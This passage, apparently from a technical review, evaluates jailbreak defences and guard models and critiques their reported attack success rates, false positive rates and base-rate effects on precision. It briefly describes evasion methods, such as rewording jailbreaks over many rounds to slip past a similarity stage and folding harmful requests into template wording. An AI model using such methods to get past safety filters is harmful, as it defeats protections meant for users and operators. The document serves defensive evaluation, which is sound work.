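Neither version reports the attack success rate with no defence, so the tables don't show how much of the protection comes from the model's own refusals. For a rough comparison, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, ran seven kinds of attack on an undefended Llama 3 8B and found success rates between 4% and 45%. Wang and colleagues report 84% for a model of the same family and size, even with a self-reminder. Differences in the questions, attacks and scoring could account for the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to read the rates in the table as general properties of these models.

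All the defences worked very well against templates that contain the question in plain text, which make up 72 of the 74 stored templates. Wang and colleagues attribute this success to the weakness of those attacks. RePD had a larger advantage over the other defences on attacks that change the form of the question, and on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the prompt to get past the defence.

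To measure what the store contributes, Wang and colleagues also ran RePD without retrieval, only asking the model to state the user's real question before responding. Adding retrieval lowered the attack success rate on all 11 models. The rate fell from 0.34 to 0.12 on Vicuna 7B and from 0.03 to 0.01 on Llama 3 70B, so the store prevented 22 successful attacks per 100 attempts on the weaker model and 2 on the stronger one. A current model might benefit even less, unless attacks have improved as much as models have.

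### Numbers that disagree

Several figures in the text of the published paper don't match its tables. The right-hand column below gives simple averages across the 11 models.

| Claim in the text | Result in the tables |
|---|---|
| The average false positive rate is 8.2% | 4.1% for RePD and 2.4% for RePD-M |
| Without retrieval, attack success is 0.54 on Vicuna and 0.45 on Llama 2 | 0.16 to 0.34 on Vicuna and 0.14 to 0.22 on Llama 2, depending on model size |
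| With retrieval, it is 0.31 on Vicuna and 0.25 on Llama 2 | 0.06 to 0.12 on Vicuna and 0.05 to 0.06 on Llama 2 |
| Retrieval also lowers the false positive rate on these models | The rate rises on three of the six, falls on one and stays the same on two |
| RePD-M does 24.3% better than RePD on attack success | The average rate is about 70% lower |

All the figures in the left-hand column also appear in the 2024 version, although the published paper has new results in its main table and five more models. Some of the left-hand figures may be left over from earlier experiments.

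The tables are also inconsistent. RePD's attack success rate on Vicuna 7B is 0.33 in the main comparison, 0.12 in the test of retrieval and 0.06 against adaptive attacks. Attacks that adjust to the defence should succeed more often than others, but here they have the lowest rate. Different mixtures of attacks might explain this, but the paper doesn't give the mixture for each test.

The results for randomisation are odd too. RePD replaces some words in its own instructions at random so that an attacker can't tune a prompt to one fixed wording. On Vicuna 7B, this cut the success of adaptive attacks from 0.76 to 0.06. On Llama 3 8B, it apparently raised their success from 0.04 to 0.23, and the other four 2024 models in the test show the same reversal. The values for these five models are close to those for RePD-M and RePD in the main comparison (0.05 and 0.21 for Llama 3 8B), so the table may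 contain the wrong results.

These problems don't undermine the finding that RePD did better than a self-reminder on all 11 models in the main table. But RePD's exact error rates are too uncertain to use for planning a real service.

### Harmless prompts in elaborate wording

A false positive here is a harmless prompt that the protected model refuses. Wang and colleagues measured the false positive rate on 200 questions from ChatGPT, which they had told to write one-sentence questions with a clear and legal purpose. The 5% rate for Vicuna 7B corresponds to 10 refusals and has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%.

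One-sentence questions are the easiest harmless prompts for this kind of system to classify, because they contain no template to confuse with a jailbreak. People also write long, harmless prompts that give the model a persona, a list of rules and an answer format. A teacher might ask a model to play a strict examiner who never leaves the role. Such prompts have the same general form as many jailbreaks, and the 200 questions include none like them.

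A later system, *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), had a slightly better test, with 1,000 harmless prompts, of which 100 were role-play. The system wrongly flagged 16 of them (1.6%). The paper doesn't divide these errors between role-play and plain prompts, but both of its printed examples are role-play. If all 16 were, the false positive rate for role-play would be 16%.

One example asks the model, as a software engineer, to suggest a debugging exercise for interns, and resembles a stored prompt that asks the model to be a "Coding Mentor". The other asks for a one-day itinerary in Rome, and resembles a stored prompt with blanks for a destination, a budget and a number of days.

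Chang and colleagues say that the system was too cautious in matching these requests to old jailbreaks, but a simpler explanation may be that the two stored prompts aren't jailbreaks. Their printed parts contain nothing harmful, and the travel prompt looks like an ordinary template that somebody put in a jailbreak collection by mistake. GuardrailAgent chooses its collections automatically, partly by their number of downloads and likes, and nobody reviews the entries. A wrong entry can then cause false alarms for every user who writes something similar. RePD has 74 templates, which one person could check in an afternoon.

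### Attacks that aren't in the store

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) argues that most defences rely on existing jailbreak prompts, which limits how well they generalise to unknown attacks. A template store seems especially vulnerable to this problem.

Wang and colleagues tested RePD on jailbreak templates missing from its store. The attack success rate was slightly higher than for stored templates but stayed below 0.15 on all four model families. They suggest that asking the model to extract the question is a defence on its own, and that a matching example only improves it. This is plausible, since the version without retrieval also stopped most attacks. But they don't report how similar the missing templates were to the stored ones. People often copy a jailbreak and change a few sentences, so the store may contain a near copy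 of a template that is missing from it.

GuardrailAgent deals with new attacks differently. Its store has about 2,400 complete jailbreak prompts rather than templates with gaps, and it handles a new prompt in two stages:

1. It compares the prompt with the stored ones and calculates a score from the three most similar. If the score is high enough, it refuses the prompt.
2. Otherwise, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of 30 research papers about jailbreaks, and refuses it if it fits one of the methods they describe.

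The system doesn't extract the user's question, so a harmless question in jailbreak wording gets the same refusal as a harmful one. This does little harm if only attackers use such wording, but curious people also try jailbreaks with questions that the model would have answered anyway.

In its main test, GuardrailAgent flagged 93.1% of jailbreak prompts before the protected model read them, compared with 67.6% for Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta. However, the stored prompts and summaries already covered most of the attack methods in the test, so the 93.1% is mainly a result for known methods. Among these methods, and counting a later check on the model's answer, the system caught every attack that used either of two fixed templates, but only 70% to 77% of attacks from a method that keeps rewriting its prompts.

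Chang and colleagues also had a language model reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds each, so that they would no longer resemble the stored ones. This succeeded for 232 prompts (16%). The second stage caught most of these, and only 48 passed both stages, compared with about 99 (6.9%) without rewording. The rewording may have removed the features that make a jailbreak recognisable, or made the attack less coherent. But the rewording was designed to evade only the first stage, so the test doesn't show how the system would do against an attacker who tries to evade both.

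GuardrailAgent can also add attacks to its store automatically. When a prompt passes the input check but the system flags the model's answer, it adds the prompt to the store. In a test that began with an empty store, detection rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 jailbreak prompts. This process depends on catching the harmful answers, and in a separate test, the output check caught only 15.9% of the successful attacks that had passed the input check. Those were hard cases, since the input check had missed them even with a full store, but they are also the most important attacks to add.

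The input check takes 6.8 seconds and costs about $0.006 per prompt, mostly because it calls a language model several times. A similarity search alone, like GenCache's, would be much faster.

### Extracting the question without a store

Since asking for the question helps even without retrieval, a developer might not need a store. In *CCFC*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a model several fixed examples of how to extract the core question from a prompt. Their system then sends two prompts to the protected model. One contains only the core question, and the other contains the user's full prompt with the core question before and after it. If the model refuses either prompt, or a safety check finds either answer harmful, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the answer to the longer prompt.

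This reduces the problem of lost context in RePD-M. In the patient tutor example, the longer prompt still includes the child's age and the three-sentence limit. However, the protected model has to write two answers to every request that passes.

On Vicuna 7B, four kinds of attack succeeded 88% to 100% of the time without a defence. With CCFC, their success rates were 6%, 0%, 2% and 2% according to the paper's table, but 2%, 4%, 4% and 2% according to its text. All the rates in the table are even numbers, which would fit 50 prompts per attack, so the two sets probably differ by only one or two prompts where they disagree. Either set is a large improvement. However, the scoring only searched for refusal phrases, so it would count a useless answer as a successful attack.

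A prompt can also contain more than one request. A user might ask for a cake recipe and a way into someone else's email account, and a system that extracts only one question could pick the recipe. *SAID* (2025) describes a defence that asks the protected model to list all the intentions behind a prompt. The defence then tests each intention separately and rejects the whole prompt if the model refuses any.

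Chen, Wang and colleagues use the model's answer to find the question. Their system, SENTINEL, starts from the observation that an answer is usually about what the user really wanted, however much other text the prompt contains. As the model writes, SENTINEL divides the prompt and the unfinished answer into short overlapping pieces, and gives each piece a weight. It chooses the weights that minimise

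Σ pᵢqⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) − α [Σ pᵢpₖ d(xᵢ, xₖ) + Σ qⱼqₗ d(yⱼ, yₗ)],

where pᵢ is the weight of prompt piece xᵢ, qⱼ is the weight of answer piece yⱼ, and d is the squared distance between the embeddings of two pieces. The weights for the prompt add up to 1, as do those for the answer. The first sum is small when the heavily weighted parts of the prompt and the answer have similar meanings. The terms in brackets reward variety, so that the weight doesn't all go to a single piece. The number α sets how much variety counts.

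Suppose that a prompt has two pieces, some role-play wording and a question about cars, and that the answer so far has one piece, also about cars. The squared distance to the answer is 1.6 for the role-play and 0.4 for the question, and the distance between the two is 1.2. If α is 0.75 and the role-play has weight *p*, the expression becomes

1.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) − 0.75 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1.2 = 0.4 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*(1 − *p*).

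This is smallest when *p* is 1/6, so the question gets a weight of 5/6. SENTINEL then keeps the words with the highest weights and uses the model's internal activity to estimate how harmful they are. If the estimate is too high, it stops the answer and adds a refusal.

With SENTINEL, attack success was between 0% and 7% on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The false refusal rate was 2% to 3% on ordinary prompts but 21% to 34% on harmless questions that sound harmful. For Mistral 7B, the rate on those questions rose from 2% without SENTINEL to 25% with it.

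SENTINEL can't screen a prompt before the model reads it, and it needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give to outsiders. But its evaluation measures how well it finds the question, which Wang and colleagues don't report for RePD. The measure is the chance that a random word from the real question gets a higher weight than a random word from the surrounding text. It was often close to 1 in tests with three kinds of attack, compared with about 0.5 for random weights. Without a similar measurement for RePD, nobody can tell whether an attack succeeded because the model extracted the wrong question or because it extracted the right one and answered it.

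None of these papers tests a defence on a current flagship model. The protected models in CCFC and SENTINEL date from 2023 and 2024, and Chang and colleagues deliberately chose three older models with weak built-in protection. Testing on weakly protected models makes the effect of a defence easier to measure, but gives little idea of how much the defence would add to a model that already refuses most known jailbreaks. Companies are still interested in retrieval. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Apple on a guard model that uses retrieval to detect malicious requests in real time.

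### When there is no separate question

An attacker can work a harmful request into the wording of a template, leaving no separate variable part. A system that extracts the text in a template's gap then has nothing useful to extract, even if it has matched the right template.

A language model may still work out what the user wants. In *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, Kim, Na and Choi (2025) gave GPT-4o prompts of this kind and asked it to choose the underlying request from a list of 22. It was right 86.59% of the time, against about 5% for random guessing. A screening system would probably do worse, because stating the request unaided is harder than choosing it from a list. Even so, the result favours asking a model to describe the request in its own words, as *SAID* does, over extracting its text from the prompt.

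## How errors at each step combine

The IBM method stops a harmful prompt only if the prompt matches the right template, the split isolates the right words and the classifier grades those words as harmful. Each step can fail, so the method misses more harmful prompts than the classifier's error rate alone would suggest.

### Recall of the whole chain

Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts arrive and 90% match the right template. The system splits 95% of those correctly, and the classifier catches 90% of the correctly split prompts.

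| Step | Prompts handled correctly so far | Prompts lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 900 | 100 |
| Splitting | 855 | 45 |
| Classifying | about 770 | about 85 |

Recall is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%. This assumes that the system passes unmatched prompts to the language model and that the classifier misses every badly split prompt. If the classifier flagged half of them, recall would be 79%.

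These rates are invented, but the rate for splitting has some support. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to separate jailbreak templates from the harmful questions inside them, and it was right 95% of the time. The 90% for the classifier may be too high, since a classifier that sees only the variable part can't avoid some errors. IBM's sentence-matching system, which works differently, had a recall of only 0.33 in its small test.

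Sending unmatched prompts to a second classifier recovers some of the losses. The general classifier in the earlier example has a recall of 80%, so it would catch 80 of the 100 prompts lost at the matching step and raise total recall to 85%. But if 40 of those 100 had matched a wrong template instead of no template, those 40 would never reach the second classifier, and total recall would be 82%. If the general classifier checked all 1,000 prompts, it would catch 800, which is more than the template chain catches alone.

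### When the steps fail together

Multiplying the rates gives the exact overall recall if the developer measures each step on the prompts that came through the previous one. Developers often test the components separately, in which case multiplying assumes that the errors are independent. With separately measured rates of 90%, 95% and 90%, recall could be as low as 75%, if no prompt fails at more than one step, or as high as 90%, if the failures overlap completely.

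Some prompts are likely to cause errors at more than one step, because unusual wording can cause trouble at every step and claim 1 uses the same classifier for matching and grading. This overlap reduces the total number of misses, since a prompt that fails at two steps counts as one miss, but it also makes the second, general classifier less useful. If the wording that prevented a match also confuses the general classifier, so that it catches only half of the unmatched prompts, total recall is 82% instead of 85%.

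Piet and colleagues tested two jailbreak detectors together. One is a classifier that reads the prompt. The other, called active monitoring, puts different harmful questions into the prompt's template and checks whether a language model answers them. Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had obtained a harmful answer, but only 75% of those the classifier had missed. The published percentages are consistent with as few as seven missed prompts, so this is weak evidence that the detectors miss the same attacks.

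There is better evidence that the detectors raise the same false alarms. Each one wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts. If their errors were independent, the combined rate would have been about 2%, but it was 1.1%.

### What rarity does to precision

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 1%, the screen correctly flags about 770 prompts and wrongly flags 9,990. Its precision is 770/10,760, or about 7%.

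In general, if π is the share of prompts that are harmful,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

The table applies this formula with recall fixed at 77%.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 7% | 2% |
| 1% | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| 8% | 99% | 87% | 57% |

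When harmful prompts are rare, better recall barely improves precision. If the screen caught all 1,000 harmful prompts, its precision would rise only from 7% to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 44%. Adding the second classifier slightly lowers precision. If it receives 10% of the harmless prompts and wrongly flags 5% of those, total false flags rise to 14,985 and precision falls to about 5%.

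Test sets usually hide this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations of detectors that look for attacks in records of AI agents' actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their detectors gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless record 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2%, it raised 12 false alerts for every correct one.

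A 1% false positive rate is plausible for a good filter, but not guaranteed. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports average rates of 1.1% to 1.4%, depending on the model, for a detector that reads a model's internal activity. On Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, the rates were 2.9% to 6.1%.

### How rare harmful prompts are

Published estimates of the share of harmful prompts range from about 0.3% to almost 10%, mainly because they count different things. *WildChat* (2024) ran two toxicity classifiers on messages to a public chatbot. One flagged 8.12% of user messages, the other flagged 6.05%, and 3.73% were flagged by both. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic user text in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations that users chose to share, depending on the classifier. For conversations from Perplexity, an AI search service, the range was 1.7% to 3.7%.

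*PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts the share of malicious queries in real use at 8%, citing older chat logs. That figure is probably too high for most services. A toxicity classifier may flag an insult or a sexual story that the operator allows, and miss a politely worded question about poisoning someone.

The figure is much lower for jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, generated an answer to each, and manually checked the about 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool had flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27% of the sample. The true share could be higher, because they didn't check prompts with unflagged answers.

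*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out harmful requests the filter missed, so it isn't the share of requests that were harmful. A screen with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 20 times as much traffic even if no requests were harmful.

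Operators rarely know the true share of harmful requests, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible shares. It also recommends using a false positive rate that reflects the service's normal traffic, because deliberately difficult test cases can exaggerate the number of false alarms.

### Adjustment, advice and review

At 7% precision, a system that adjusts every flagged prompt alters about 13 harmless requests for each harmful one. That might be worthwhile for a filter that stops people from building weapons, but it is hard to justify for one that keeps an airline's assistant from giving out recipes, even though the patent's definition of harm covers both.

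A low false positive rate can still affect many users. At a 1% rate, someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a day has about a 40% chance of having at least one altered that day, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't independent in a template system, because people reuse templates. One employee might have the same weekly report request altered every time while her colleagues never notice a problem. *PromptShield* (2025) says it is doubtful that any provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks even 3% of harmless use.

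If the system only gives advice, users whose prompts are wrongly flagged can still send them unchanged, but so can users with harmful prompts. Human review takes the decision away from the user, but reviewing 10,760 flags at two minutes each would take about 360 hours.

Sending flagged prompts to a stronger classifier would take fewer resources. In one version of Anthropic's system, a small classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one instead of refusing it, so the small classifier's false alarms use computing time but don't immediately affect users. If a second check on the 10,760 flags kept 95% of the correct ones and removed 95% of the false ones, about 731 correct flags and 500 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to 59%, while recall would fall only from 77% to 73%. The improvement would be smaller if the same wording fooled both classifiers.

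### False alarms from surface wording

Harmless prompts often contain words that also appear in harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) uses short English questions to test whether language models refuse such prompts. *OR-Bench* (2024) is larger, with 80,000 prompts, including 1,000 especially hard ones, and adds 600 toxic prompts so that a model can't do well by answering everything. Both were designed to test language models' refusals, but researchers now also use XSTest to test input filters.

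A typical harmless prompt in XSTest is a question about how to kill a computer process. Arbiter, a guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.8% of these prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for a guard model that doesn't write out its reasoning. XSTest's developers caution that the test can reveal a model's weaknesses, but a good score doesn't establish that the model is generally reliable.

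The effects of suspicious words in a prompt can accumulate. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a model's instructions.

| Guard model | False positive rate with one such word | With three |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 2.65% |
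| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |

Each group has only about 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is four false alarms. Granite's increase from 2 to 12 is more convincing.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found much higher false-positive rates on harmless prompts about security and related subjects. Its best prompt-injection detector had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set, where it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. It flagged 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of those the researchers wrote to be difficult. A simple keyword filter flagged 23% of the two groups combined, although it caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, which were designed for broader safety tasks, flagged 15% and 18% of the harmless prompts, but each missed more than half of the attacks.

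No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the public security-related prompts. In one training run, the best detector gave almost a third of all the harmless security-related prompts an attack score of at least 0.9, so they weren't borderline cases. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts but left many on the public ones. These results are from a stress test, and a service whose users rarely discuss security would have far fewer false alarms.

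The text around a request can also affect whether a detector flags it. Shire and Kim put harmless prompts inside a data format, padded them with other text or added an official-looking instruction at the start. The best detector flagged 81% of these prompts, compared with 38% of the full set of harmless security-related prompts without these changes. A template screen that removed the surrounding text before grading might avoid some of these false alarms, but Shire and Kim didn't test one.

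Typing errors can have a similar effect. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report that their guard model of the same name, built for Russian and English, wrongly flagged 1.6% of normally typed Russian requests and 26.2% of those typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Across the 15 guard models they compared, including their own, the false positive rate was 1% to 9% on normal requests and 3% to 24% on a set that included altered text. They also developed the Russian test.

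Specialists may get more false alarms than other users. The earlier version of Anthropic's weapons filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. It refused only 0.38% of production traffic overall.

### How a template store ages

A template store describes the prompts that people sent when the operator built it. Users later take on new tasks, copy new phrases from websites or stop using elaborate instructions. A developer can also change an application's fixed wording overnight, and then none of its prompts match the old search pattern.

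If the share of harmful prompts that match the right template falls from 90% to 60%, and the other rates stay the same, the chain's recall falls from 77% to 51%. If the general classifier checks unmatched prompts, recall falls only from 85% to 83%.

Jailbreak wording also changes over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and tested it on prompts from the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained it every week, using its own outputs as labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining it on human labels gave the same result.

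The real rate of change may differ, because most of the jailbreaks came from a simulation. The researchers had 76 templates from Jailbreak Chat and used the site's votes to estimate which ones people would have tried each day.

Retraining on a detector's own verdicts works only while new attacks resemble old ones. The weekly-trained detector caught 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods that weren't in its training data, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%. Active monitoring tries ten questions in a suspicious template, each about a different kind of harm, and identifies the template as a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. An operator could use this method to find new templates for a store of jailbreaks. However, it often failed when part of the attack was nonsense text, because the language model couldn't separate the template from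 the question.

The best design may also change as a store ages. Abbasi and colleagues measured the share of an agent's tool calls that used tools the detector had seen in training. When that share fell below about half, the ranking of their detectors reversed, because some of them relied on recognising the tools. A template matcher similarly relies on recognising wording, so a comparison made when 90% of prompts match may not hold when only 40% do.

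The match rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor because it needs no labels. It can reveal a general change in wording, but it is almost useless for detecting a change in attackers' wording alone. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful and all of them stop matching, the match rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The match rate can also stay high while prompts match the wrong templates.

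Measuring errors separately for each template can expose such problems. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic groups similar conversations and looks for groups that seem concerning but receive few flags from its safety classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. An operator could compare templates in the same way and have a reviewer read some flagged and unflagged prompts from each one.

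Errors on unmatched prompts are harder to measure. If one unmatched prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads a random sample of 1,000 will find about one, which is too few to estimate recall. She could find more by reading the prompts that a general classifier flags, but she wouldn't see those that both systems miss. The operator can partly fill this gap by rewriting known harmful requests in the style of recent prompts and checking how many the screen catches.

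## How it compares with other ways of moderating input

Instead of using templates, most systems that screen prompts look for forbidden words, run a trained classifier on the whole prompt, or wait until the model has started to answer. No published test appears to compare the patented method with any of these alternatives, so a comparison has to rely on separate tests and on how each method works.

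### Word lists and word statistics

The simplest filter checks a prompt for words or phrases on a list. Anyone can add an entry in seconds, and the operator can tell a user exactly which word caused the flag. But the filter misses harmful requests that use other wording, and it flags harmless uses of listed words.

Fang and Fang (2026), in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, tested a keyword filter on three sets of jailbreak and toxic prompts mixed with harmless ones. The filter took 10.8 milliseconds per prompt and averaged 65.4% detection accuracy and a 7.7% false positive rate. Its accuracy fell to 55.3% on new attacks. Fang and Fang don't define detection accuracy. If it includes correct decisions on harmless prompts, the filter's recall (the share of harmful prompts it caught) was lower than its accuracy. In one set, where half the prompts were harmless, the accuracy was 62.1% and the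 false positive rate was 8.3%, which would mean a recall of about 33%.

A statistical classifier learns from labelled prompts how much each word should count. Many use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the prompt and rare elsewhere:

weight = (number of times the word appears in the prompt) × ln(N / n),

where N is the number of prompts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that a collection has 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 contain "a", 200 contain "bank" and 5 contain "robbing". If each word appears once in a new prompt, "a" gets a weight of 0.1, "bank" 3.9 and "robbing" 7.6. The classifier multiplies each weight by a learned number, which is positive for words typical of harmful prompts and negative for words typical of harmless ones, and adds up the results.

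The classifier uses the whole prompt, so it can learn that "story" makes "robbing" less worrying. But TF-IDF ignores word order, so "a guard stops a thief robbing a bank" and "a thief stops a guard robbing a bank" get the same score.

### Small trained detectors

Fang and Fang compared the keyword filter with their own detector, Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement (APD). Like the patented method, it tries to isolate the harmful part of a prompt and repair it, but it has no template store:

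1. It computes an embedding for each word or piece of a word.
2. A neural network compresses the embeddings into a short code, and its training encourages it to keep malicious and harmless content in separate parts of the code.
3. Another program links the words according to the similarity of their embeddings and measures how tightly the resulting network is connected.
4. A small classifier uses the code and these measurements to label the prompt.
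5. If the label is malicious, the system removes or rephrases the malicious part and sends the rest to the language model.

APD had a detection accuracy of 92.3%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a delay of 12.3 milliseconds. Its accuracy was 89.7% on new attacks. Without the compression network, accuracy on the original sets fell to 82.7%, so trying to separate the two kinds of content seems to help detection.

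The evidence for the repair step is weaker. Harmful outputs fell by 87.4%, but a system that deleted most of every flagged prompt could also achieve that. Fang and Fang don't measure how often APD removes the right words, or whether users still get a useful answer. They list perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, among their metrics but report no results for it.

A small detector can also do badly outside the task it was built for. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, on five collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The two versions had average F1 scores of only 21.5 and 22.9 out of 100. Meta trained the detector mainly to recognise attacks, so a harmful question in plain words can easily get through.

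### Guard models that read the whole prompt

Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, is a language model trained to compare a text with a list of risk categories and write a verdict. WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard work in much the same way, although Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" tier.

Published scores for the same guard model can differ a lot. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (*GLiGuard*, 2026) and Yang and colleagues each report average F1 scores on five test sets. In the table, B means billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

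| Guard model | Average F1 in Zaratiana and colleagues | Average F1 in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 82.5 | 74.6 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 88.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.7 | 85.6 |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of test sets. Three of the five sets are the same in both papers, and Llama Guard 4's scores on those differ by at most 1.1 points. The other two sets that Zaratiana and colleagues used consist mainly of clearly harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 4 scored 98.0 and 97.2 on them. A model that flagged almost everything would also do well on such sets. Yang and colleagues instead included an older set called Aegis, on which Llama Guard 4 scored 60.7.

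*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on its own guard models, gives higher averages on seven test sets. The 0.8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 90.9, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 of about 92 and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts.

HaloGuard's developers used a language model to write much of its training data. For each kind of harmful request, they generated a harmless one with a similar topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Such pairs can teach a model to distinguish a story about robbing a bank from a plan to rob one. The developers report that most of the harmful prompts HaloGuard seemed to miss were mislabeled in the test sets. They may be right, but checking labels only where the model failed can only improve its score, since some of its apparent successes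 may also depend on wrong labels.

Independent comparisons are rarer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre created one, GuardBench. *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, from IBM Research, reports that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. IBM's original paper, *Granite Guardian* (2024), uses a different measure and reports a 0.871 probability that the model rates a random harmful text above a random harmless one.

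Guard models used to be slower than a similarity search. On one high-end graphics processor, Zaratiana and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which writes its verdict one token at a time, took 423 to 486 milliseconds. Their own 0.3-billion-parameter model, GLiGuard, scores all the possible labels at once and took 26 to 73 milliseconds, with an average F1 of 87.7. IBM's sentence-matching system took 55 milliseconds per request in one test, and GenCache's template lookup took about 60. The hardware differed, but these figures give no reason to think that template matching is faster than a small guard model.

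Long prompts are harder for guard models to classify. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes splitting a long prompt into overlapping windows, checking each separately, and flagging the whole prompt if any window looks unsafe. A 10,000-token prompt needs about four 4,096-token windows. If each window had a 4.3% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance for the whole prompt would be 1 − 0.957⁴, or about 16%. The true figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring windows share text.

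Unfamiliar text can also mislead a guard model. HaloGuard's developers found that unbalanced training data could lead a model to score text as unsafe just because it was in a non-Latin script. As a result, a Chinese sentence about nice weather got a near-maximum unsafe score. Zaratiana and colleagues list harmless trigger words and harmful requests framed as role-play among the weaknesses they still want to fix.

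### Models that follow a written policy

An ordinary guard model learns its categories during training, but some models accept a new policy with each request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes a developer's written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text violates the policy. IBM's Granite Guardian also accepts the user's own criteria and can write out its reasoning before its verdict.

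This suits the patent's loose definition of harm. An airline that doesn't want its booking assistant to give out recipes could add a sentence to its policy about requests unrelated to travel, without collecting examples or retraining anything. It would still need to test the new policy, because one added sentence can change verdicts on other prompts. The classifier might now treat a request for a vegetarian meal on a flight as a request about cooking.

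A model can get better at following custom rules without getting better at recognising common harms. Ollama (2026), a service for downloading and running models, lists a safety F1 of 0.79 for Granite Guardian 4.1, released in April 2026, compared with 0.81 for version 3.3. But on a test that involves checking several written constraints, balanced accuracy rose from 0.458 in the older version to 0.844 in the newer one, where guessing would score 0.5.

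A written reason is easier for a user to understand than a similarity score. But it takes longer to produce, and it may not be what led the model to its verdict.

### Classifiers that look up labelled examples

Retrieval can help a classifier that uses no templates. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Meta that has a library of complete prompts labelled safe or unsafe. For each new prompt, the system finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones. A language model reads the new prompt with these examples and their explanations, and estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

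An operator can add examples to the library within minutes to hours, whereas retraining a model usually takes days to weeks. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding examples, using a collection of image-generation prompts unlike those in Class-RAG's training data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The AUPRC was 0.229 with only the original library and rose to 0.791 when they added 1,691 examples from this collection and another.

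Chen and colleagues also tested versions of the prompts with altered spelling, spacing or punctuation. The average score across the original and altered prompts was 0.235 with the original library and 0.677 with the added examples. (One of the paper's tables gives 0.912 instead of 0.677, but its individual results average 0.68.) The average was 0.303 with no examples, so examples from the wrong kind of prompt were worse than none. A template store built from one company's prompts could cause a similar problem at another company.

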